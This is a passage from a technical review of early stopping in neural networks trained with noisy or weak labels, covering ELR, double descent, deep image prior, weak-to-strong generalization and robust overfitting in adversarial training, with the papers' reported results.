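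Their remedy, early-learning regularisation or ELR, keeps training but adds a term to the loss that holds the network to its own earlier predictions:

cross-entropy + (λ/n) · Σ log(1 − ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩).

Here pᵢ is the list of probabilities the network gives for training example i, and tᵢ is a running average of those probabilities from earlier in training. The inner product ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩ is large when the two agree, which lowers the loss.

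Suppose an image with two possible classes is mislabelled, and both the network and the running average give the true class a probability of 0.9. Cross-entropy pushes the true class's score down with strength 0.9. With λ = 3, the value Liu and colleagues used for evenly spread label errors on CIFAR-10, the new term pushes it up with strength 1.2, so the network keeps the right answer. On a correctly labelled image, both pushes point the same way, so the network keeps learning from it.

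The table gives their test accuracies for a 34-layer network. The cross-entropy figures come from an earlier study that used the same network and training procedure.

| Labels replaced at random | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, ELR | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, ELR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.0% | 91.2% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 81.9% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| 60% | 74.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 59.3% |
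| 80% | 53.8% | 73.9% | 18.1% | 29.8% |

ELR also helped when the errors confused particular classes with one another. With 40% of labels wrong in this way, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.7% to 73.3% on CIFAR-100. On Clothing1M, a million photographs from online shops with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong, the gain was smaller, from 69.1% to 72.9%. The comparison does not include ordinary early stopping, so it does not show how much ELR improves on stopping at a well-chosen epoch.

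The method needs both the running average and the extra term in the loss. On CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, accuracy fell to 38% when Liu and colleagues used the network's latest output in place of the average. Without the extra term, the averages eventually came to match the wrong labels too.

### Stopping the layers at different times

Wrong labels damage the last layers of a network first. In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained an 18-layer network on noisy CIFAR-10 labels for different numbers of epochs. Each time, they froze the layers up to a certain depth, reset the rest, and trained the reset layers on clean labels. The resulting accuracy measured how useful the frozen layers were. With more training on the noisy labels, early layers improved for longer than later ones and then degraded less.

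In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), training networks on entirely random labels sometimes helped them learn from fresh images afterwards and sometimes hindered them. The harm came from the later layers, which had specialised in the random labels.

A single stopping time for the whole network is therefore a compromise. In progressive early stopping, Bai and colleagues instead train the full network for 25 epochs on CIFAR-10 and freeze its early layers. They then reset the later layers and train them for seven epochs, then reset the last layer and train it for five.

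A further step keeps the training images whose labels agree with the network's predictions and trains on those. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each point. "Pair" noise changes labels to the next class in the list, and with "image-dependent" noise, the errors depend on what is in the image.

| Label noise | Ordinary training | All layers stopped at 25 epochs | Progressive stopping | Progressive stopping, then training on the kept images |
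|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, 20% | 84.0% | 82.6% | 85.9% | 92.4% |
| Evenly spread, 50% | 75.5% | 70.8% | 75.9% | 87.5% |
| Pair, 45% | 63.3% | 60.6% | 62.4% | 88.4% |
| Image-dependent, 40% | 77.0% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 89.7% |

Progressive stopping beat stopping all the layers together in every row, but by itself it did little better than ordinary training, and slightly worse on pair noise. The figures come from separate comparisons, so small differences mean little. Most of the gain came from using the stopped network to select images and then training on those. At 50% evenly spread noise, 95.5% of the selected images had correct labels, and they included 81% of all correctly labelled images, compared with 94.7% and 75% after ordinary early stopping.

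The method adds several epoch counts for the user to set. Changing the last two had fairly little effect on accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but Bai and colleagues name the extra settings as the method's main limitation.

### Measuring memorisation

Researchers usually measure memorisation as the share of mislabelled training examples for which the network predicts the wrong label given in the training data. This share is above zero even for a network that has memorised nothing, because a network guessing at random among ten classes will predict that label one time in ten.

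*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) uses a measure with no such offset. It is how much a network's prediction reveals about the noisy label to someone who already knows the true class. If the errors are random, an image holds no information about its noisy label beyond the true class, so any such information in the prediction must come from memorisation. In 89 training runs on MNIST, the measure on training images rose with the share of memorised labels, but it stayed near zero on held-out images with newly drawn noisy labels.

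They also trained a network on labels that were all wrong. Its test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned to predict digits that the images did not show. Its predictions therefore still carried information about the true class, despite the low accuracy.

Baygorrea and Gomes tested whether a simpler quantity could signal when to stop. They multiplied the uncertainty of each prediction by its distance from an even guess. The product is zero when the prediction is an even guess or completely certain, and it peaks in between. With up to 40% of the labels wrong, the peak came before memorisation, and stopping there did about as well as established rules. At 60% and above, the peak fell within the memorisation phase, and stopping there lost much more accuracy. The rule also did worse than others when mislabelled examples were always assigned to the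 next class. The tests covered one kind of network and two small datasets.

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, compute the gradient of each training example's loss in the last layer and count how many directions these gradients effectively spread over. If ten directions share the variation equally, the count is ten. This count rose while networks memorised wrong labels and fell afterwards. In one series of runs, the count peaked at about 29 with clean labels and 97 with 60% wrong labels.

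This pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors. Of the 100 training images that added most to the count at its peak, 94 had wrong labels. In several settings the rise began before test accuracy dropped, but Bathula and Joshi identified where it began only after training had ended, so it is not yet a stopping rule.

### Clean labels in the reported results

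People with badly labelled data often have no clean labels for choosing when to stop training, yet many published accuracies depend on such labels. Liu and colleagues note that, in one of their comparisons, the results for rival methods are the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training. For ELR+, a version of their method with two networks and other additions, they used a separate validation set.

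The way the epoch was chosen changed the ranking of two methods on CIFAR-10 with 90% noise. DivideMix reached 76.0% accuracy at its best epoch. ELR+ reached 75.2% when Liu and colleagues chose the epoch with a validation set, and 78.7% when they reported its best epoch.

Held-out images with noisy labels can often be used to decide when to stop training. Bai and colleagues held out 10% of the training images, with labels as unreliable as the rest. Toner proved a guarantee for such labels, but only when the errors are spread evenly over the classes. In experiments, however, noisy held-out labels worked about as well as clean ones for other kinds of noise too, which Toner calls surprising and could not fully explain.

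### A network fitted to one noisy image

Early stopping can also remove noise from an image without a training set. Deep image prior, a method introduced by Ulyanov and colleagues, gives a convolutional network a fixed random input and adjusts the weights to make the output match a single noisy image. The output resembles the clean picture before it reproduces the noise, because convolutional networks produce smooth shapes more readily than differences between individual pixels. Training is therefore stopped before the noise appears.

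The same approach works for measurements other than noisy copies, such as medical scans, as long as a formula describes how the measurement arises from the picture. It is therefore a new way to solve the inverse problems for which Landweber's iteration was designed, and its iterates show the same semi-convergence. Someone who knows the noise level could compare it with the residual to decide when to stop, but the noise level is usually unknown, and there is no clean picture to check against.

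*Towards the Automation of Deep Image Prior* (2019) adds artificial noise to the image before fitting. Because this noise is known, the method can measure how much of it appears in the output at each step, which indicates how much of the real noise the network has fitted. *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead measures how much the output varies over a window of recent steps and stops when this variation reaches a minimum.

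Variation in the output can mislead on detailed images, because the output may fluctuate while the network is still learning fine texture. *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a hypothetical second noisy copy of the same image. If the noise in the two copies is independent, the average squared difference between the network's output and the second copy equals the true error plus a constant, apart from small random fluctuations. The second copy therefore works as a validation set, and the difference is smallest close to the best stopping point.

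With only one image, the copy used for checking has to be made from that image. For colour pictures, Huang and colleagues compare one colour channel of the output with a different channel of the noisy image, since the channels tend to show the same shapes with partly separate noise. For greyscale images, they hold out about 2% of the pixels. In a third version, they train the network on a copy of the image with added noise and check the output against another copy with different added noise.

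None of these copies is fully independent, but a moderate amount of shared noise does little harm. If the shared noise has a tenth of the variance of the rest, then in the simple model that Huang and colleagues use, the rule stops training when the network has fitted 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of the noise. The error grows with the square of that fraction, so less than 1% of the noise variance remains in the picture.

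The table shows how far each stopping rule fell short of stopping at the best step on Urban100, a set of highly structured pictures. The shortfall is in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of squared error, so a 3 dB shortfall means about twice the error.

| Noise | Variation of the output | Colour channels | Extra noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.75 dB | 0.18 dB | 0.20 dB |
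| Poisson | 2.94 dB | 0.19 dB | 0.18 dB |
| Impulse | 3.15 dB | 0.24 dB | 0.34 dB |

A shortfall of 2.75 dB means nearly 90% more squared error than at the best step, and one of 0.18 dB means about 4% more. On another set, Set14, the rule based on variation was only 0.64 dB short with Gaussian noise, so it is weak mainly on detailed pictures. Huang and colleagues used the clean pictures to find the best step and score the rules, but the rules use only the noisy image, so they would work the same way in practice.

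### A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels

Labels can also be wrong because a less capable model produced them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned large language models on the answers of smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the large model recovers. If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model would be right 90% of the time after training on true labels but reaches 75% after training on the small model's answers, it has recovered half the gap.

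The students generally did better than the models that had labelled their data. But when Burns and colleagues trained strong students to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, those with much weaker supervisors began to copy the supervisors' mistakes. These students' accuracy on true labels rose and then fell during training.

On language tasks with a large gap between the models, stopping at the point chosen with true labels recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than stopping at the point chosen with weak labels. Burns and colleagues point out that this is not a usable method, because their setting assumes that true labels are missing. The difference does indicate how much a better stopping rule might gain.

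Held-out weak labels are a poor guide to when to stop training, because a weak model's mistakes are not random. If the weak model is right 70% of the time, a student that copied it perfectly would score 100% on its labels, while a student that was always right would score 70%. A validation set of weak labels can therefore reward copying the weak model's mistakes, which early stopping is supposed to prevent. Random errors don't cause this problem, because no student can predict them on examples outside its training set.

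Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the weak labels. It works on much the same principle as ELR. With this loss, using true labels to choose the stopping point added only about 5 points, so the student depended less on stopping at the right moment.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, explain part of the effect in a much simpler setting. Their teacher and student both have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, but the student's layer is much larger. Medvedev and colleagues prove that early stopping allows the student to outperform the teacher even though it learns only from the teacher's labels. A student trained until it matched the teacher everywhere would also copy its errors. Stopping early helps because gradient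 descent fits the student's strong directions first, and the teacher's errors lie largely in the weak ones. The proof shows that a good stopping time exists, but a user without true labels would still have to find it.

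## When the best network comes after the noise is fitted

Many of the networks in the previous section lost accuracy as they fitted wrong labels, so stopping them earlier would have helped. But some networks recover when training continues, and some large ones barely get worse, so stopping before interpolation isn't always best when the data are noisy.

### Test error that falls twice

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths for up to 4,000 epochs. In the narrowest networks, which could not fit all the training labels, test error fell throughout training. In networks just wide enough to fit the labels, test error fell and then rose, as in the textbook curve. In the widest networks, test error fell, rose until training had fitted nearly all the labels, and then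 fell again. Nakkiran and colleagues call this last pattern epoch-wise double descent.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Training for longer raises it. When it is about equal to the number of training examples, the network can only just fit every label. Few solutions do so, and changing one to fit wrong labels spoils its predictions elsewhere. When the network has more capacity than it needs, many solutions fit the training data, and gradient descent can find one that fits the wrong labels with less harm to its other predictions. If this explanation is right, early stopping helps only in a fairly narrow range, where the network can barely fit its data. Nakkiran and colleagues call the hypothesis informal because they have no principled way to determine how wide that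 range is.

None of their experiments without added label noise showed the second descent over epochs. With 10% wrong labels, test error was sometimes lower at the end of training than at the first minimum. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), test error also fell twice for wide networks on CIFAR-100 with 10% random labels, but stopping at the first minimum gave lower test error than training to the end.

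### Two learning speeds in one network

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, reject the explanation based on complexity. They argue that the curve is a sum of ordinary U-shaped curves that reach their minima at different times. In least squares, each direction adds

s·w*²·(1 − hs)²ᵗ + v·[1 − (1 − hs)ᵗ]²

to the prediction error after t steps, which is the error formula for a single weight multiplied by s. The larger hs is, the earlier this sum reaches its minimum.

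One of their examples has a strong feature with s = 1 and a true weight of 1.5, and a weak one with s = 0.0225 and a true weight of 10. The learning rate is 0.05 for both. The two features have the same amount of signal, because s·w*² is 2.25 for each. The errors below use a noise variance of v = 1.5, chosen here to make the effect easy to see.

| Step | Error from strong feature | Error from weak feature | Total |
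|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 2.15 | 3.06 |
| 69 | 1.42 | 1.93 | 3.35 |
| 814 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| End of training | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The total error has a first minimum at step 20, when the strong feature is close to its best point. It then rises as training fits the noise in the strong feature, and falls again as training slowly fits the signal in the weak feature. It does not drop below its step-20 value until step 178. A patience of 150 steps would therefore end training before then and return weights with an error 27% above the later minimum.

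After 814 steps, the strong feature has fitted all its noise. Heckel and Yilmaz avoid this by giving each feature its own learning rate, so that all features reach their best point at the same step. If the weak feature's learning rate is 44 times larger, the second descent disappears and the total reaches 1.80 at step 18, a quarter below the best result with a single rate. The best rates depend on the signal and the noise, which users do not know, so in practice they would have to tune the rates.

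The layers of a network, like features, can learn at different speeds. Heckel and Yilmaz trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise and found that the network's strongest singular directions belonged mostly to the last layer, which therefore learned much faster than the other layers. A smaller learning rate for that layer removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. In ResNet-18 the later layers learned fastest, and slowing the second half of the network had the same effect on the test error curve.

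Two observations favour their explanation. Double descent over epochs also occurs in models with far fewer weights than examples, which do not interpolate the data. In the five-layer network, the variance kept growing throughout training, whereas theories of double descent in model size predict that it rises and then falls. Their theory does not cover the deep networks, because they prove an upper bound on the error only for a network with one hidden layer, and the proof requires a width that grows at least as the tenth power of the number of examples.

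### Why very large models overtrain less

A second descent requires a rise before it, and in very large models the rise can be small. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, traced this to the weakest directions that the data determine at all. The noise that full training puts into a weight is proportional to 1/s, so the damage depends on how close to zero the strengths come. For n examples with random inputs and d weights, both large, the smallest nonzero strength in their scaling is

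(√(n/d) − 1)².

The smallest nonzero strength s approaches zero as the number of weights approaches the number of examples, so the noise in the weakest directions grows without limit. With twice as many weights as examples, the smallest nonzero strength is 0.09, and full training multiplies the noise variance by up to 12. With ten times as many, it is 0.47, and the factor is about 2. The extra weights mostly create directions with s = 0. Gradient descent never moves along these directions, so they pick up no noise and do no harm if the initial weights are small.

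Advani and colleagues checked this on networks with a fixed random first layer, trained on 300 noisy examples from a teacher network with 30 hidden units. They varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 16,326. The gap between the best test error and the final test error was largest near 300 hidden units, the number of examples, and was smaller for narrower and wider networks.

Early stopping still mattered in these experiments because large size limited the damage from overtraining but did not eliminate it. When each network was stopped at its best point, the largest had the lowest error. After much longer training, the best network had only about 60 hidden units, because the labels contained as much noise as signal.

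### Cats, dogs and automobiles

In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used a training set of 7,000 CIFAR-10 images. The 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs had correct labels, and each of the 1,400 automobiles had a label of "cat" or "dog" chosen by a coin flip. A network could learn the automobile labels only by memorising them. After each stage of training, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová measured the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs and the share of automobiles whose random label the network had not yet fitted.

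They compared networks with about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per image:

- a convolutional network with fixed random filters, in which only the output layer learns
- a two-layer convolutional network
- convolutional networks with four and six layers
- two residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a signal past some of the layers, with nominal depths of 16 and 28.

All the fully trained networks ran for 1,500 epochs at a constant learning rate, with squared-error loss and no weight decay or data augmentation. The curves average about 30 runs from different starting weights.

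As the previous section would suggest, the network with fixed filters and the smaller or shallower trained networks reached a minimum error on new cats and dogs, and then their error rose as they memorised the automobiles. The larger and deeper networks had their lowest error after they had fitted every random label, and it hardly rose afterwards, so stopping them early would have brought no visible improvement.

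Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then changed the conditions to see whether the result held.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss, random crops and flips, and a falling learning rate, in five architectures with about 2.7 million weights | Test error settled on a plateau after the networks had fitted all the random labels |
| Other optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes | Large deep networks kept a smaller gap between final and best error than small or shallow ones |
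| 1,536 to 9,216 training images, and up to 80% random labels, in a residual network | Test error ended close to its lowest value, but that value varied a great deal |
| Random labels on cats and dogs instead of automobiles | Mostly the same result, though some architectures trained with squared error still had a visible gap |

The last change matters most because a cat labelled "dog" directly contradicts the rule for telling cats from dogs. An automobile has no correct label in this task, so memorising one may not disturb what the network has learned about the two animals. Even with mislabelled cats and dogs, the deeper networks usually lost little, but only about 10% of the labels were wrong, because a coin flip gives the right label half the time.

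These results are hard to reconcile with the ResNet-18 experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues and of Heckel and Yilmaz, where test error rose with 20% label noise on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, more than 200 per training image, so it was not too small by this measure. The tasks differ in the number of classes, the number of images and the training recipe. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used only two classes, and they present their finding as a hypothesis about image classification. Their networks also had not reached full interpolation. Every training image was classified as labelled, but the squared error was still above zero and falling when training ended, so test error might still rise with longer training.

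### A model in which the end of training is best

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solved a simpler problem exactly to show that fitting every random label can be the best policy. Its inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the number of examples n grows in proportion to d. A linear rule labels most inputs +1 or −1, and the remaining fraction ε get either label with equal probability. The learner is gradient flow with a fixed kernel σ(r), where r is the inner product of two inputs divided by d.

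In many dimensions, two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so r is close to 0 for every pair except an input with itself, for which r = 1. Apart from a constant that does not affect the errors, the table of kernel values for the training set then reduces to two parts:

μ₁² · (table of r) + μ⋆² · (identity table), with μ₁² = σ′(0) and μ⋆² = σ(1) − σ(0) − σ′(0).

The linear part carries what the model learns over to new inputs. The identity part lets the model correct its output at one training input with almost no effect anywhere else. The kernel angle γ, defined by tan γ = μ₁/μ⋆, measures the balance between the two parts.

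The model can therefore fit a random label with a correction specific to that training point. At the end of training it fits every label exactly, yet its predictions on new inputs are those of linear ridge regression with a penalty of b = μ⋆²/μ₁², which is built into the kernel. Early stopping can help only if that penalty is too small.

The right size follows from the labels. A linear function of the inputs can explain a fraction a² = (2/π)(1 − ε)² of their variance. The rest, 1 − a², acts as noise, so the ideal penalty is (1 − a²)/a². Comparing it with b gives the threshold

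tan γ_c = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2), or more simply sin γ_c = (1 − ε)·√(2/π).

If γ is at most γ_c, the test error falls until the end of training. If γ is larger, the error reaches its minimum at a finite time and then rises.

For a kernel angle of π/5, or 36 degrees, the built-in penalty is 1.89. A Gaussian kernel exp(−η(1 − r)) with η of about 1.85 has this angle. When 20% of the labels are random, the ideal penalty is 1.45, which the built-in penalty already exceeds, so training to the end is best. When 40% are random, the ideal is 3.36 and stopping early helps. The two penalties are equal at 26.3% random labels. Above that threshold the gain from stopping is small. The contours that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová draw for this kernel run from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of test error.

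The threshold does not depend on the number of examples per dimension or on the size of the initial weights, although both affect how much early stopping helps. As in Stark and Steinberger's result on ridge penalties, the rule must have no preferred direction relative to the strong directions of the data.

A kernel exactly at the threshold has a lower error at the end of training than any other kernel in the family has at any stopping time. Below the threshold, stopping early doesn't reduce the error, but the penalty is too large, so the final error is higher than it could be. The lack of a late rise in test error therefore doesn't show that a model is good. In a test on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian kernels, some kernel widths gave a clear late rise and others almost none, and the final errors differed substantially among the widths with almost no rise.

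A network that predicts best after fitting the noise goes beyond benign overfitting, in which a model that has fitted noisy labels exactly still predicts well. Bartlett and colleagues, and Liang and Rakhlin, worked out conditions for benign overfitting in 2020. A model that meets them can still have predicted slightly better at an earlier step, so these conditions don't determine whether stopping early would help.

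Fitting the noise does harm some models. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) corrects an earlier claim that boosting, which adds small decision trees one at a time, does not need early stopping. With 20% label noise and 1,024 examples, early stopping combined with shrinkage, which scales down the contribution of each tree, cut the excess error to a fifth. The comparison changed both settings at once, so it does not isolate the effect of stopping. The earlier claim held up on two nearly noiseless medical datasets.

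### Shallow networks that lose what they learned

The kernel in this model is fixed, whereas a deep network learns its features. Theories of feature learning have so far covered only shallow networks, and they support early stopping. The previous section described one such result, by Han and colleagues, for a small convolutional network.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied networks with m hidden units whose training labels depend on a single hidden direction in the inputs, plus noise. Using methods from statistical physics, they found three stages:

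1. In the first stage, the network finds the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together, and the gap between them is negligible.
2. In a long middle stage, training error falls slowly while test error stays roughly constant. The weights of the second layer grow.
3. After a time proportional to m, the two errors separate. The network goes on to interpolate the noisy labels, and its test error rises to that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data.

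Montanari and Urbani call the last stage feature unlearning because the network loses the hidden direction it had found. Their calculation replaces the network's errors with random functions that have the same averages and correlations. They support the calculation with simulations and two rigorous results about when overfitting can begin.

The middle stage may partly explain why large networks seem to need no stopping rule. Wider networks start to overfit later, so a run of fixed length may end before overfitting begins. That would not fully explain the experiment with cats and dogs, because the large networks there had already fitted all the random labels. The same experiment does agree with the theory on shallow networks, since the two-layer network got worse as it memorised.

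### Overfitting in adversarial training

The clearest case for early stopping in large networks comes from adversarial training, with no added label noise. An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier answer wrongly. Adversarial training defends against such inputs by attacking each training image and training the network on the altered version. Robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies under attack.

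Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust test error reaches a minimum and then rises, even as robust training error keeps falling. The table gives results for attacks that change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, or 4 steps for ImageNet. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
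|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10 the minimum came shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. Smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but these still rose, and none reached as low a minimum.

The finding changed how researchers read earlier progress. TRADES, a more elaborate training method, had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement over ordinary adversarial training. With the same network and attack, Rice and colleagues got 42.3% by stopping the ordinary method early. When they trained TRADES to convergence, it ended at 50.6%. They chose the best epoch for these comparisons on the test set, but a validation set worked almost as well. For a smaller network, using 1,000 held-out images to decide when to stop gave a robust error of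 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best epoch.

Other remedies, used without early stopping, worked less well than early stopping alone. At the end of training, the smaller network had a robust error of 48.8% with cutout, which hides a patch of each image, and 55.2% with weight decay. Adding a large set of extra images labelled by another classifier gave an average error of 47.1%, which varied widely between epochs. Combining the extra images with early stopping reduced the error to 40.2%, the only result clearly better than early stopping alone.

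Larger networks did not help here as they did in the experiment with cats and dogs. Wider networks had lower robust error, but at every width there was still a gap between the best epoch and the last. Researchers have proposed several causes, including label noise. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that the overfitting is severe when the attack may change each pixel by up to 8 steps and much milder when the limit is 2, so it grows with the difficulty of the task.

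Networks trained with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts the shape of each weight update, reached 40–44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 10 to 15 epochs, compared with 25–35% for stochastic gradient descent. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still found late overfitting in several runs and recommends early stopping based on robust error on a validation set.

The choice of validation measure is critical in fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy under a stronger, multi-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The network still resisted the single-step attack used in training, so the drop did not show in the training curves. This collapse is different from the gradual overfitting that Rice and colleagues studied.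 A stopping rule can catch it only by testing the network against the stronger attack, and must then return the weights saved before the collapse.

### Training runs of fixed length

In 2020, Rice and colleagues wrote that standard practice outside adversarial training was to use very large networks and train them for as long as possible. Practitioners often saved the best weights, but these were usually among the last because test error tended to keep improving. The cross-entropy recipe in the 2026 experiments with cats and dogs follows the same practice. Its schedule, fixed before training begins, raises the learning rate for five epochs and then lowers it to a hundredth of its peak at epoch 400. Stopping early on such a schedule skips the low learning rates planned for the end.

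For large language models, the number of passes through the data matters more than the number of steps. Montanari and Urbani point out that, under weak assumptions, the gap between training and test error stays negligible while every example is new to the model. A model that reads each passage of its pretraining text only once therefore has little chance to memorise that text at the expense of its performance on new text, and the computing budget can set the length of the run. Repeated passages make such memorisation more likely.

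Fine-tuning usually makes several passes through a much smaller dataset than pretraining, so the ordinary risk of overfitting returns. Burns and colleagues saw overfitting in the preference task when they fine-tuned language models on a weaker model's labels. The networks that improved after fitting noisy labels were image classifiers with at most a few million weights, and the errors in their labels were random, unlike a weaker model's errors.
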